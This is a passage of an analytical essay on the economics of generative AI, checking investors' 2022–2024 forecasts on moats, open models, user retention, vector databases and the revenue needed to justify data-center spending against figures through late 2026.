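"Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?" lists six moats, including having more money than rivals, having scarce chips and already having a sales force, but doubts that any of them would last. It also says the market could be enormous, "somewhere between all software and all human endeavors," and therefore expects "many, many players and healthy competition at all levels of the stack." It calls this good news. Andreessen Horowitz, which published the article, invests in startups and so had a reason to welcome such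 competition.

A market for similar products can still have few sellers. Suppose training a competitive model costs $100 million a year, which is within the range the authors mention, and a model company spends half its revenue on serving customers. It then needs $200 million in annual sales to pay for training. If customers spend $1 billion a year on models, at most five companies can break even, however similar their models are. If training costs $500 million, only one can. Companies selling identical models will also undercut each other, which leaves them less money for training.

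The authors' own evidence supports the same conclusion. They wrote that the leading model companies' advantage rested on high capital requirements, data on how people used their products, and scarce talent, "not on unique model architectures." A rival could therefore know how to build a model and still be unable to afford it. They also credited Nvidia with strong moats. The chip companies used the same factories largely because one manufacturer, TSMC, was believed to make nearly all the chips the authors listed. Sharing a manufacturer makes the chip designers look alike, but it also indicates extreme concentration in chip manufacturing.

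Casado and Wang (2023) offered a better argument for weak moats that August in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*. They described an "anti-moat" in older kinds of AI, where the leader spends heavily to find out what works and followers copy the results for a fraction of the cost. In their hypothetical example, a cherry-picking robot costs $20 million to develop at 80 percent accuracy and $1 billion at 95 percent. They suspected something similar was true of generative AI. If so, heavy spending would give a model company only a short lead. Still, they expected startups to protect themselves with scale and distribution, two of the moats Casado and his co-authors had doubted in January.

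Whether capital is a moat therefore depends on how quickly followers catch up, and on whether customers will pay extra for the best model instead of using last year's. Investors at the firm were still discussing this in February 2026, when the introduction to an episode of The a16z Show suggested that leading labs could raise three times as much money as all the companies built on their models combined, and "consume the entire application layer."

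The investor Sam Lessin also thought moats were weak, but he concluded that this would favor incumbents over startups, according to Foundation Capital's *Incumbents vs. Startups*, from late 2023. He thought startups had no protected technology, and that each new model wiped out whatever advantage they had in data. He expected big companies that already had customers to add AI to their products.

### A Google engineer's case for open source

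In May 2023, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked document in the newsletter SemiAnalysis under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. It was one Google employee's opinion, although many people took it for the company's view. SemiAnalysis told readers that it disagreed with the document. Fortune (2023) identified the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, who had circulated the memo inside Google in early April. The memo's timeline runs to April 15, so he presumably added to it after first circulating it.

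Sernau argued that Google and OpenAI were both losing to open source. In February, Meta had released the code for its new language model, LLaMA, but not the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone leaked the weights about a week later. Hobbyists and university researchers were soon producing improved versions, often with a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

LoRA makes it much cheaper to fine-tune a model. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in the large tables that hold a model's weights. LoRA keeps each table fixed and learns two much thinner tables, whose product is added to the original. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, a full update contains about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables, each with sides of 4,096 and eight, contain about 65,500 in total, or 256 times fewer. One developer fine-tuned LLaMA this way within hours on a single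 graphics card.

Some of the results were impressive. Vicuna cost $300 to train, and its makers said it was about as good as Google's Bard chatbot, although Sernau himself called their method of evaluation "suspect." Koala, from Berkeley, cost $100. Human judges preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. That measure is generous because it counts ties in Koala's favor. Koala would meet it even if 30 people in 100 preferred Koala, 22 had no preference and 48 preferred ChatGPT.

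These prices also left out the most expensive part, since Vicuna and Koala were built on LLaMA, which Meta had paid to train. Vicuna's developers also used conversations that people had had with ChatGPT. The memo showed that followers could cheaply copy much of what a leader had already done, as Casado and Wang would later argue, but not that they could produce the next leading model. Sernau compared the open models with ChatGPT and Bard, not with the newer GPT-4. LLaMA's license also prohibited commercial use.

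Sernau predicted that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it became more open. He also wrote that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable. The second claim is easier to defend, but it depends heavily on what counts as "comparable."

The day after the leak, Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group whose work had contributed to several open models, agreed with the memo that big companies' technical moats were eroding, but thought their business and resource moats "aren't going anywhere." The group had good reason to favor open source, which makes its doubts more convincing.

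### If models become free, who gains?

Jerry Chen, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, thought the real question Sernau had raised was which layer would make money. *The New Moats* (Chen, 2017) had argued that startups could use AI to build lasting advantages. Chen revised the essay in June 2023, and Greylock's podcast episode *Jerry Chen* (2023) covers the new version.

Chen mainly argued that open source lowers the value of the layer where it appears and moves that value to the layers next to it. Linux and Android, for example, made software companies less dependent on Windows and the iPhone. Open models would likewise make application companies less dependent on model companies. If a startup pays a model company $30 of every $100 it earns, and a free model lets it do the same work for $10 of rented computing, it keeps another $20. In 2017 Chen had expected the big cloud companies to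 get most of the benefit from open source, but he now admitted he had been wrong.

The startup keeps that $20 only if its rivals do not use the same free model to cut their prices. Chen argued that the startup needed old-fashioned moats, such as a trusted brand, or software so embedded in a customer's daily work that switching would be a nuisance. He particularly liked products that combined data from several of a customer's systems, since the owner of any one system could not easily copy them. He warned that many startups were thin products built on ChatGPT, and gave Jasper's competition with OpenAI as an example.

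He also allowed that if ever bigger models won, "perhaps scale becomes the ultimate moat." That would favor companies with enough money and chips to train them, including Inflection AI, whose chief executive was his colleague at Greylock. Inflection had plenty of both, but they were not enough. It had too few customers, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff.

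Bessemer Venture Partners' *The biggest beneficiary of the artificial intelligence space race* (2023) argued instead that consumers would benefit most. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost under $500,000, a tenth of the price two years earlier. The free writing tools in products such as Notion and Google's often cost more to run than they brought in. Because everyone could buy the same AI, Bessemer expected competition to push prices toward zero and leave companies with smaller profits than investors imagined. Its warning, "Investors beware," is more believable because venture firms don't usually publish such warnings.

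Users can get most of the value of a product while the company selling it is still very profitable. Suppose a designer would pay $500 a month for an image generator but gets it for $30, and serving her costs the company $10. Her consumer surplus, the difference between what the product is worth to her and what she pays, is $470, and the company makes $20. She receives about 96 percent of the $490 of value created, yet the company keeps two thirds of its revenue as profit, and with ten million customers like her it would make $200 million a month.

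Internet search has worked much like this. *The Race to Capture Value* (Lauten and George, 2023) also predicted that consumers would be the biggest winners from AI, and cited research that valued search engines at as much as $17,500 to a user. Google charges those users nothing, yet it made $120 billion from search in the first nine months of 2022, according to Kahn's 2023 article. Bessemer's prediction of shallow profits therefore needs to be tested separately from the prediction about consumers.

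Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, has since gone much further than Bessemer. According to a post on a16z's feed, he said that users will get 99.9999 percent of AI's value. That percentage is best read as a figure of speech, because at that ratio AI companies could keep $1 billion only by creating $1 quadrillion of value, several times what the world produces in a year.

### The cloud as a precedent

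Lauten and George, who were also at Andreessen Horowitz, looked for an answer in the last big change in business software, the move from programs on companies' own machines to cloud services. They studied 262 public software companies whose combined annual revenue had grown from $99 billion in 2003 to $587 billion in 2023. Established companies kept 55 percent of the market, and their revenue more than tripled to $323 billion even though newcomers took the rest.

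Newcomers won about half of revenue in applications and 40 percent in infrastructure. Lauten and George thought this was because companies find it easier to replace an application than the systems underneath it. They also noticed that incumbents were moving faster than they had in the shift to the cloud. Siebel had taken more than three years to answer Salesforce with a cloud product for managing customers, whereas most large software companies had released something with generative AI within months of ChatGPT. Lauten and George were not very impressed by these early products, many of which just added a chat box to existing software.

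The study's categories are a little odd. Lauten and George counted a company as an incumbent if it went public before the stock market bottomed out in the early 2000s, and as a startup if it went public afterwards. Google went public in 2004, so its cloud revenue would count as a startup's, while GitHub's revenue counts as an incumbent's because Microsoft bought it. The sample excludes startups that failed before going public, so the results are better evidence of how revenue was eventually divided than of a typical startup's chances.

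The cloud providers are an awkward precedent for the firm's January essay. They ran the same chips, which Bornstein and colleagues had taken as a sign of weak moats. Yet Lauten and George put Amazon's share of the cloud market at 33 percent, Microsoft's at 22 percent and Google's at 10 percent, which matched the order in which the companies had entered it. Lauten and George also compared OpenAI's position to Amazon's in the early years. If the model market developed the same way, three companies would hold about two thirds of it, which is hard to reconcile with "many, many players."

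### What each view implied for 2026

None of these writers set a deadline, and several said they were writing about the long run. The table gives a reasonable reading of what each argument implied for 2026, with evidence that would count against it.

| Source | What one would expect by 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bornstein and colleagues | Many companies with large sales in every layer | A few companies holding most sales in a layer, year after year |
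| Sernau's memo, in Patel and Ahmad | Open models as good as the best closed ones, and few people paying for closed models | Customers spending heavily on closed models when good open ones are free |
| Chen | Application companies keeping more of each customer's payment as open models improve | Model companies raising their share or taking over the applications |
| Bessemer Venture Partners | Very low prices and thin profits, with most of the benefit going to users | Large, lasting profits at AI companies |
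| Lauten and George | Incumbents still growing while newcomers slowly gain share | Incumbents shrinking, or newcomers gaining almost nothing |

Lauten and George argue that the right measure is all business software revenue, not just sales of AI products. Newcomers took about 20 years to win 45 percent of that market, a little over two percentage points a year. At that pace they would have gained only about seven points by late 2026, although Lauten and George expected AI to spread faster than the cloud had.

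Falling prices are weak evidence for any one of these views, because nearly all of these writers expected them. What customers pay for the newest models is better evidence. A model as good as GPT-3 could become almost free while businesses spend more every year on the best one available. Bessemer would then be right about the price of old technology, but Sernau would be wrong about what people were willing to buy.

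## How the maps were redrawn in late 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, a year after their first essay on generative AI, Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of Sequoia Capital published a new market map in "Generative AI's Act Two." The essay listed five things their earlier forecast had got wrong and five it had got right. Apart from Benaich, few investors grade their own forecasts in public. By then, some people in Silicon Valley had begun to doubt that generative AI was useful, and Huang and Grady agreed that many AI companies lacked either a product that customers badly wanted or a lasting advantage.

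### Five admitted errors

As investors in AI, the partners had little to lose by admitting two of their errors, since both meant that the field had grown faster than they had predicted. They had expected models to improve much more slowly, and they had not foreseen how far demand would exceed the supply of Nvidia's chips. Waits were so long that AI companies could charge a subscription for skipping the line.

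The chip shortage is hard to reconcile with another passage in the essay, where the partners wrote that demand for many applications had begun to level off. Both could be true if a few companies were using most of the chips, and the funding data suggest this. *Generative AI VC Trends* (Burke, 2023) reported that corporate investors took part in about 27 percent of that year's deals with generative AI startups, but that those deals made up about 90 percent of the money. Microsoft and Amazon committed part of their investment as cloud computing instead of cash.

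The other three admissions were less comfortable because they concerned startups' chances of making money. Huang and Grady had expected model companies to concentrate on research and leave products to application companies, but the most successful products came from companies that did both. Huang and Grady kept the forecast, writing that the separation "hasn't happened yet," and again set no deadline.

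They had also underestimated incumbents. In 2022 they saw crowding mainly in image generation and copywriting. A year later, Google had released Bard and Duet, Adobe had released Firefly, and many parts of the market had "more competition than opportunity." Later web traffic supports this correction, at least for Google. Moore reports that in August 2026 ChatGPT had only about twice as many web visits as Google's Gemini.

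Finally, the partners changed their view of what protects a company from competitors, arguing that workflows and networks of users did so better than the data it collected. They gave no figures for this, and their own complaints about retention count against it. Later evidence is mixed. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reports that for most of 2025 fewer than 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big model provider. Half of ChatGPT's desktop users were still active after a year, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. Habit could explain that loyalty as well as workflows could, and users can still switch quickly. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), Claude's share of the American chatbot app market rose from 1.5 percent in January 2026 to 13.1 percent in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3 to 38.1 percent.

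### Five claimed successes

The partners gave themselves credit for predicting that generative AI would be "a thing," a prediction that was hard to get wrong. They cited venture capital investment, among other signs, but that evidence was weaker than it looked. Burke counted $23.2 billion committed to generative AI startups in 2023 up to October 15, of which about $15.3 billion came from Microsoft's and Amazon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI. The remaining $7.9 billion was on pace only to match 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

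Huang and Grady listed two more successes, but it is unclear what would have counted as a failure in either case. The first was their claim that developers were the key to the market, and their evidence was the variety of startups that had pitched to them, including AI matchmakers and music communities. The second was the fierce debate over copyright, ethics and existential risk, which would have counted as a success regardless of which side was winning.

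Their claim that "killer apps" had emerged would have been false if no product had found a mass audience, but ChatGPT's 100 million users were enough to confirm it. The standard was still loose, because a popular product could hardly fail every test they used. Character.AI qualified because its average session lasted two hours, GitHub Copilot because it made programmers 55 percent more efficient, and Midjourney because of its revenue.

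The partners also claimed that AI products were moving beyond autocomplete and first drafts toward agents that finish a task. This could have proved wrong, and in September 2023 it was mostly hope. Their main example, new Midjourney controls for moving the camera and filling in parts of a picture, still required a person to direct every step. Coding agents confirmed the claim over the next two years.

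### How often people came back

Sequoia's biggest worry was that people tried AI products and did not return. The partners measured this with the ratio of daily to monthly active users, which is the number of people who use an app on an average day divided by the number who use it at least once in the month. Sequoia put the median for generative AI apps at 14 percent. At that ratio, the average user opens an app on 4.2 days of a 30-day month. Some of the best consumer companies had 60 to 65 percent, or 18 to 20 days, and WhatsApp had 85 percent.

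This comparison was lopsided because it set the median AI app beside the best apps of other kinds. People also have less reason to open a copywriting tool every day than a messaging app. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans defended daily use as the right measure, arguing that WhatsApp wasn't really working for anyone who opened it once a month. He estimated that 5 to 15 percent of people found a use for generative AI every day, and that at least twice as many knew how to use it but found it useful only once a week. He asked why most people were indifferent to generative AI if it was so important.

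By December 2025, ChatGPT's ratio of daily to monthly users was well above Sequoia's median. The table gives ratios for five assistants. Those for Grok and Meta AI are calculated from the user counts in Moore and Moore's article.

| Assistant | Daily-to-monthly ratio | Days used in a 30-day month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43.5% | 13.1 | Cohen and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 10.8 | Moore and Moore |
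| Grok | 25% | 7.5 | Moore and Moore |
| Gemini | 21% | 6.3 | Moore and Moore |
| Claude | 19.5% | 5.9 | Cohen and colleagues |
| Gemini | 17% | 5.1 | Cohen and colleagues |
| Meta AI | 16% | 4.7 | Moore and Moore |

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) used worldwide mobile data from the research firm Sensor Tower, while Moore and Moore took their ratios for ChatGPT and Gemini from YipitData. The two firms' figures differ by several points, but in both, ChatGPT is far ahead of Gemini and far behind the best consumer apps of 2023. The table cannot show how much any assistant improved, because Sequoia's 14 percent was a median across many apps and the table covers only a few of the best-known ones.

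Huang and Grady took low daily use to mean that people were not finding enough value. Claude is a counterexample. Its mobile users returned less than half as regularly as ChatGPT's, yet Cohen and colleagues calculated that it earned $0.076 a day per daily user, about three times as much as ChatGPT. Someone who uses a tool for a few difficult jobs a month may value it more than someone who chats with one every evening.

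An average ratio can also hide two different groups of users. An app would have a ratio of 14 percent if all 1,000 users opened it about four days a month, or if 100 opened it every day and the other 900 only once or twice a month. American data from 2026 look more like the second case. Apptopia found that almost no heavy users of AI apps quit each month, while half of light users did. About a quarter of lapsed users returned each month, mostly as light users again.

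Spending was just as uneven. Moore reported in October 2026 that nearly half of American consumers used AI but only 25 percent used it daily, and that 4.5 percent paid for a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The top tenth of spenders accounted for about half of the spending she could observe. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) is more positive about the company's own users, reporting that they use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time.

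### Categories that move

Huang and Grady regrouped their map by use instead of by what the models produced, for two reasons. They thought the market was moving from showing off the technology to solving customers' problems, and many products now handled several media at once.

The new arrangement was more useful to a buyer, but its categories could not be compared directly with those of the old map. Suppose one edition lists six text companies and four image companies, and the next sorts the same ten into five for marketing, three for design and two for law. A reader would see the text category vanish and a marketing category appear, even though no company had opened, closed or changed its product. To measure growth, the mapmaker would have to sort one year's companies under both sets of categories.

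Other investors also changed the categories on their maps. For the 2024 edition of his landscape, Turck removed the box for query engines but kept the companies in it, and he dropped a box for crypto analytics he had added only a year earlier. He split the developers of general-purpose models into commercial and nonprofit groups, citing the public quarrel between Sam Altman and Elon Musk. He also added a box for AI safety and security, which covered everything from models' factual errors to regulatory compliance. The new box shows that he now thought the subject deserved its own category, but not how many companies had entered the field since 2023.

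In March 2026, the sixth edition of Andreessen Horowitz's ranking of consumer apps became the first to admit products that had not started out as AI products, such as Canva and Notion, according to The Decoder. It also added the video editor CapCut, which had 736 million monthly mobile users. Moore explained that the distinction between "AI-first" companies and the rest no longer held. Anyone who compared the total users on the fifth and sixth lists would mistake CapCut's existing audience for new demand. Moore excluded sexual and other adult products from the seventh edition and warned readers not to take this as a fall in demand for them.

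Loose category boundaries also affect funding totals. Burke wrote that the $23.2 billion committed in 2023 was 250 percent more than the previous year's total, which implies about $6.6 billion for 2022. CB Insights had counted $2.65 billion worldwide for 2022. Burke's list included older AI companies that had adopted generative methods, and it had more than doubled since early 2023, to over 1,500 companies. The two totals probably differ more because the firms defined generative AI differently than because of missed deals.

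### PitchBook's odds of a sale or a listing

PitchBook also used its categories to forecast exits, the sales and stock-market listings through which investors get their money back. Its model used signs such as the quality of a startup's investors, how regularly it raised money and whether it was hiring. In November 2023, Burke published the average probabilities for each segment. Coding startups had the highest chance of acquisition, at 75 percent. Healthcare startups had the highest chance of a listing, at 15 percent, followed by "AI core," the segment that included model companies, at 10 percent.

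Burke published no odds for individual companies and no deadline, so nobody can judge these forecasts right or wrong. He came closest to a forecast for a single company with OpenAI, whose rising valuation he thought "underscores the potential of a public listing," but he had left that out of the model. He also described listings by the most highly valued model companies as probable, although the average for their segment was only 10 percent. Anthropic's later public offering fits his description, but it is almost no evidence about the average, because testing that would require checking every company in the segment.

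Even with a deadline, the differences between segments would be hard to test. Burke gave visual media startups a 63 percent chance of acquisition. With 50 companies in each segment, the model would predict about 38 acquisitions in code and 32 in visual media, and luck could easily produce a gap of six.

An acquisition can also disappoint investors. The data company Databricks bought the model company MosaicML for $1.3 billion, which Burke estimated at 38.5 times what investors had put in, while investors in Light Year Beyond, a Chinese AI company that was also acquired, got back about 1.2 times their money. Microsoft's later hiring of most of Inflection AI's staff fits neither of Burke's two kinds of exit.

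The averages also did not show how any single company would do. Audio startups had one of the lowest chances of success, yet by late 2025 Moore and Moore listed ElevenLabs, a synthetic-voice company, among the breakout consumer AI startups.

### Developer tools and the vector database

Sequoia published a second chart with its 2023 map, showing companies that sold computing and tools to developers of AI applications. Some, such as CoreWeave, rented out chips. Others helped developers connect a model to other software, monitor its answers or give it a company's own documents. In 2024 Turck described a similar group, whose products included routers that sent each request to a suitable model and "guardrails" that checked whether answers followed a company's rules.

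People had started to call this collection the "modern AI stack," a name Turck was reluctant to use. It echoed the "modern data stack," a fashionable set of tools for business data that had attracted a rush of investment between 2019 and 2021. Categories of those data tools had become overcrowded within a year or two, and customers later tired of paying for and combining products from many small vendors. Turck wondered whether any of the new AI categories could support a company worth several billion dollars, and which tools the big cloud and data companies would build themselves.

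Vector databases are a good test of his question because investors thought they were essential in 2023. A vector database searches text by meaning. Software first turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a simplified example can use two. A shop's refund policy might have the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and its parking rules (0.1, 0.9). A customer's question, "Can I get my money back?", becomes (0.8, 0.2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the refund policy a score of 0.74 and the parking rules 0.26. The database returns the refund policy, even if the policy doesn't contain the word "money".

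In retrieval-augmented generation, an application finds a relevant passage in a company's documents and puts it into the model's prompt, so that the model can answer from it. This made models more accurate about a company's private business. It also got around the limit of their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A company with 10,000 documents of 1,000 words each has 10 million words, and GPT-4 could take in about 24,000 of them, less than a quarter of one percent. Sequoia Capital called vector databases from companies such as Pinecone the "infrastructure backbone" of the method. If every company wanted AI that could answer from its documents, they would all need such a database.

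Longer context windows weakened that argument, at least for small collections, because a model that can read a whole contract does not need software to pick out the right page. But a window 40 times as long as GPT-4's would still hold less than a tenth of the 10 million words. Filling it for every question would cost 400 times as much as sending 2,400 relevant words, unless the model company discounted repeated text. Turck found strong opinions on both sides in 2024.

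Established database companies were a more direct threat to companies that specialized in vector databases. Turck noted that Pinecone, Weaviate and Chroma had had a very good year, but that MongoDB, which sold a general-purpose database, had quickly added vector search. MongoDB's existing customers could use the new feature without paying for a second database and copying their records into it. Vector search could therefore become universal while vector database companies struggled, much as people kept using AI to write after Jasper's early success faded.

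In October 2024, Sequoia still listed vector databases among the usual parts of an AI application. This shows that developers were using the technology but does not establish that they were buying it from specialists. Neither Sequoia nor Turck gave sales figures for Pinecone or its rivals. Without those figures for the years since, it is unclear whether vector databases were still a separate business in 2026 or had become a feature of ordinary databases.

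### Reasoning models and the essay of October 2024

Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act o1* took its name from an OpenAI model that takes time to work through a problem before answering. Earlier models had improved mainly because companies used more computing to train them. With o1, OpenAI also got better answers by using more computing on each question. Sequoia compared this to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo played out many possible continuations, scored them and chose the best, so it played better when it had more time.

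An essay or a travel plan is harder to score than a game of Go, which has a winner. Sequoia therefore considered o1 strongest in code, mathematics and science, where answers are easier to check.

Sequoia thought the model layer was "stabilizing" around four groups: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, and Meta. It expected models to keep getting cheaper because the price of using GPT-4 had fallen 98 percent since OpenAI's previous developer conference. A startup that had been paying a model company $30 of every $100 it earned would now pay 60 cents for the same work. But reasoning models produce much more text to reach an answer. If a task took 50 times as much text at the new price, the bill would be back to $30.

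Sequoia's list of four groups held up only in part. In December 2025, Meta AI had 4.2 million daily mobile users, fewer than half as many as Grok, whose app Elon Musk's company xAI had launched that January. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, ranked fourth among AI websites in January 2026, according to The Decoder. Sequoia had listed neither xAI nor DeepSeek. By October, though, Moore described a consumer market led by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which all came from Sequoia's four groups.

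Sequoia saw the best openings for startups in applications that sold finished work instead of software. Suppose a retailer pays $1,000 a month for software, at $50 for each of its 20 customer service agents. If AI handles most questions and the retailer keeps only five agents, the software company's income falls to $250. A company that charges $1 for each problem it resolves would earn $10,000 from 10,000 problems. Sierra, which makes AI for customer service, charges this way. Sequoia concluded that such companies could compete for the trillions of dollars spent on services. Customers now pay that sum mostly for people's time, and competition between AI companies could leave much less for the winners.

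Investors in the firm's funds had asked whether AI would destroy the cloud software companies in its portfolio. The firm first answered with a strong "no," because these incumbents could use the same models and already had customers and data. By October it was "no longer so sure," citing Day.ai, a startup whose software built a customer database from a user's email and calendar.

Sequoia ranked applications as the most interesting layer for venture capital and called infrastructure a "terrible place" for it. This was advice about where a venture fund could find young companies to back, though a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast of where the profits would go. Nvidia, for example, was a poor prospect for a venture fund because it was already enormous.

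The case for applications also depended on model companies staying out of them. Sequoia argued that researchers did not want to learn the details of every profession, so it made sense for model companies to "stop at the API," the connection through which other companies' software uses a model, though it allowed for ChatGPT as an exception. Huang and Grady had listed a similar forecast, of separate layers, among their errors a year earlier. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, soon became another counterexample, reaching $1 billion of run-rate revenue in six months, according to Moore and Moore.

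Programming may have been a special case, since it is the one profession that people at a model company already know well. The labs had less success with some of their other products. OpenAI's Sora video app passed 12 million downloads, but fewer than 8 percent of users were still active after 30 days, compared with more than 30 percent for the top consumer apps. Moore and Moore, investors at Andreessen Horowitz who were inviting founders to get in touch, thought none of the new features inside ChatGPT had really broken through in 2025 and saw "huge white space" for startups.

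## Whether revenue would cover the data centers, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, the month Huang and Grady published their second map, their Sequoia colleague David Cahn estimated how much customers would have to spend on AI to justify the chips companies were buying. The calculation needs only one published figure, Nvidia's sales. Cahn has repeated it about once a year since then, and the result has risen from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

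### Cahn's formula

In 2023, analysts expected Nvidia to be selling AI chips at a rate of at least $50 billion a year by December. In *AI's $200B Question*, Cahn assumed that chip owners would spend about as much on energy to run the chips as on the chips themselves, bringing the total cost to $100 billion. The companies using the chips, from startups to large firms such as Starbucks, also needed to make money. If they kept half of what their customers paid them, customers would have to pay $200 billion to cover that cost.

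Cahn has kept the same arithmetic but changed what its terms cover. In his June 2024 update, Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, the second dollar also covered buildings and backup generators. His 2023 version left out any profit for the cloud companies that rent out chips, but *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026) splits the 50 percent margin between the cloud company and the company selling the AI product. If a customer pays $100, the product company might keep $30 and the cloud company $20, leaving $50 for the data center, half of it for Nvidia.

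The table shows the Nvidia sales implied by Cahn's totals. Its last row applies his formula to the $107.6 billion in data center sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter ended October 25, 2026.

| Date | Nvidia's sales per year | Cost of data centers | Revenue required from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
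| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| November 2026 | $430 billion | $860 billion | $1.72 trillion |

The next total will probably be higher still. Nvidia expects about $130 billion of revenue in the following quarter, and data centers recently accounted for about 93 percent of its revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). With those figures, the formula gives $1.93 trillion. But the forecast includes an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Without that week, the total is about $1.8 trillion.

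Cahn also checked his result by doubling the amount that the largest cloud companies expected to spend on data centers in 2026, which most forecasts put at around $750 billion. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave a similar figure of $745 billion in July. By late October, the high ends of the forecasts from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta added up to $740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reached $828 billion by adding SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Doubling $740 billion and $828 billion gives $1.48 trillion and $1.66 trillion.

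The two methods agree partly by coincidence, because they count different things. According to secwatch.observer, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion Nvidia sold in its latest quarter, and smaller AI clouds and other businesses bought the rest. At that rate, the largest companies' Nvidia chips and the data centers around them would cost about $480 billion a year. The remaining $260 billion or so of the four companies' capital spending must go to other things, such as chips of their own design and Amazon's warehouses.

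### Lifetime revenue and yearly revenue

Cahn's totals are the revenue that one year's chips would have to bring in over their whole working lives, though people often compare them with a single year's sales. In 2023 he used the words "lifetime revenue." The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year* presented his 2024 total as an annual requirement. Business Today's *AI's $600 billion dilemma* (2025) made a different mistake by describing AI funding as surging past $600 billion, when Cahn had calculated what customers would need to pay.

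Cahn had encouraged the confusion himself. To show how far revenue fell short in 2023, he assumed that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple would each bring in $10 billion a year in AI revenue and that six other companies would each bring in $5 billion. With OpenAI's $1 billion, that made $71 billion. He subtracted this single year's revenue from the $200 billion needed and called the difference a "$125B+ hole." But if the chips lasted five years and those sales continued, the companies would take in $355 billion, more than the $200 billion needed.

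Cahn's subtraction makes sense only if companies keep buying chips at the same pace. If chips last five years, each year's chips would need to bring in $40 billion a year. After five years of level spending, companies would have five years' worth of chips running and would need $200 billion a year in total. Spending has grown quickly instead, so the amount needed in any one year is still well below his latest total.

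Comparing that total with current sales requires an assumption about how long the chips will last, which Cahn's formula does not specify. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion a month later, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). The two add up to about $131 billion.

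Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, added up the sales of 68 AI vendors and got about $123 billion a year in early 2026, including $44 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic. Replacing that $44 billion with the two companies' newer figures gives about $210 billion, which is probably too low because it assumes the other vendors' sales haven't grown since.

| Assumed chip life | Revenue needed per year to reach $1.5 trillion | Share covered by OpenAI and Anthropic | Share covered by the wider estimate |
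|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $500 billion | 26% | 42% |
| 4 years | $375 billion | 35% | 56% |
| 5 years | $300 billion | 44% | 70% |
| 6 years | $250 billion | 52% | 84% |

These shares are too favorable, because the same customers also have to pay for the chips that companies bought in earlier years. Cahn's four totals add up to $3.14 trillion, or $628 billion a year over five years, and $210 billion is a third of that yearly amount. But revenue need not be the same every year. If it started at $210 billion and grew by half each year, it would total almost $2.8 trillion in five years, although companies would presumably buy more chips in the meantime.

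Run-rate figures also need some caution. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, so its run-rate of $81 billion assumes that the latest growth will last. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI combines its subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products, so part of its figure is a forecast.

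Counting all AI spending as revenue could hide the gap. The research firm Gartner put worldwide AI spending in 2025 at $1.478 trillion, almost exactly what Cahn said customers would have to pay for the chips of 2026. Dubach shows that Gartner's total includes $298 billion of smartphones, $268 billion of servers and $209 billion of chips. The servers and chips are part of the cost that revenue is supposed to cover. Generative AI models account for only $14.2 billion of the total.

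Adding up companies' reported sales can also count the same sale twice. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, both companies may report the sale. Dubach estimated that about $11 billion of Microsoft's $37 billion in yearly AI revenue also appeared in OpenAI's figures, and removed the overlap. Counting only sales that companies had disclosed in official accounts or on calls with investors, he found a total between $63.2 billion and $72.5 billion. He promised to withdraw his main finding, that revenue is very small beside capital spending, if this stricter total reached $200 billion by the end of 2026. The total excluded Anthropic, which had not yet published accounts. Anthropic has since published them, so the total will jump partly because of better disclosure.

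### Margins, memory and advertising

The required revenue depends heavily on the 50 percent margin. If data centers cost $750 billion, it falls from $1.5 trillion to about $940 billion when the companies together keep only 20 percent of what customers pay, and rises to nearly $1.9 trillion when they keep 60 percent.

Anthropic's accounts suggest 50 percent is plausible but perhaps a little high. According to the prospectus figures Kahn reported, the company spent about $75 of every $100 it received in the first half of 2026 on computing, most of it for research. If its suppliers kept a third of that as profit, $50 reached the data centers, as Cahn assumed. If they kept a tenth, about $67 reached them, and $750 billion of data centers would require about $1.1 trillion of revenue.

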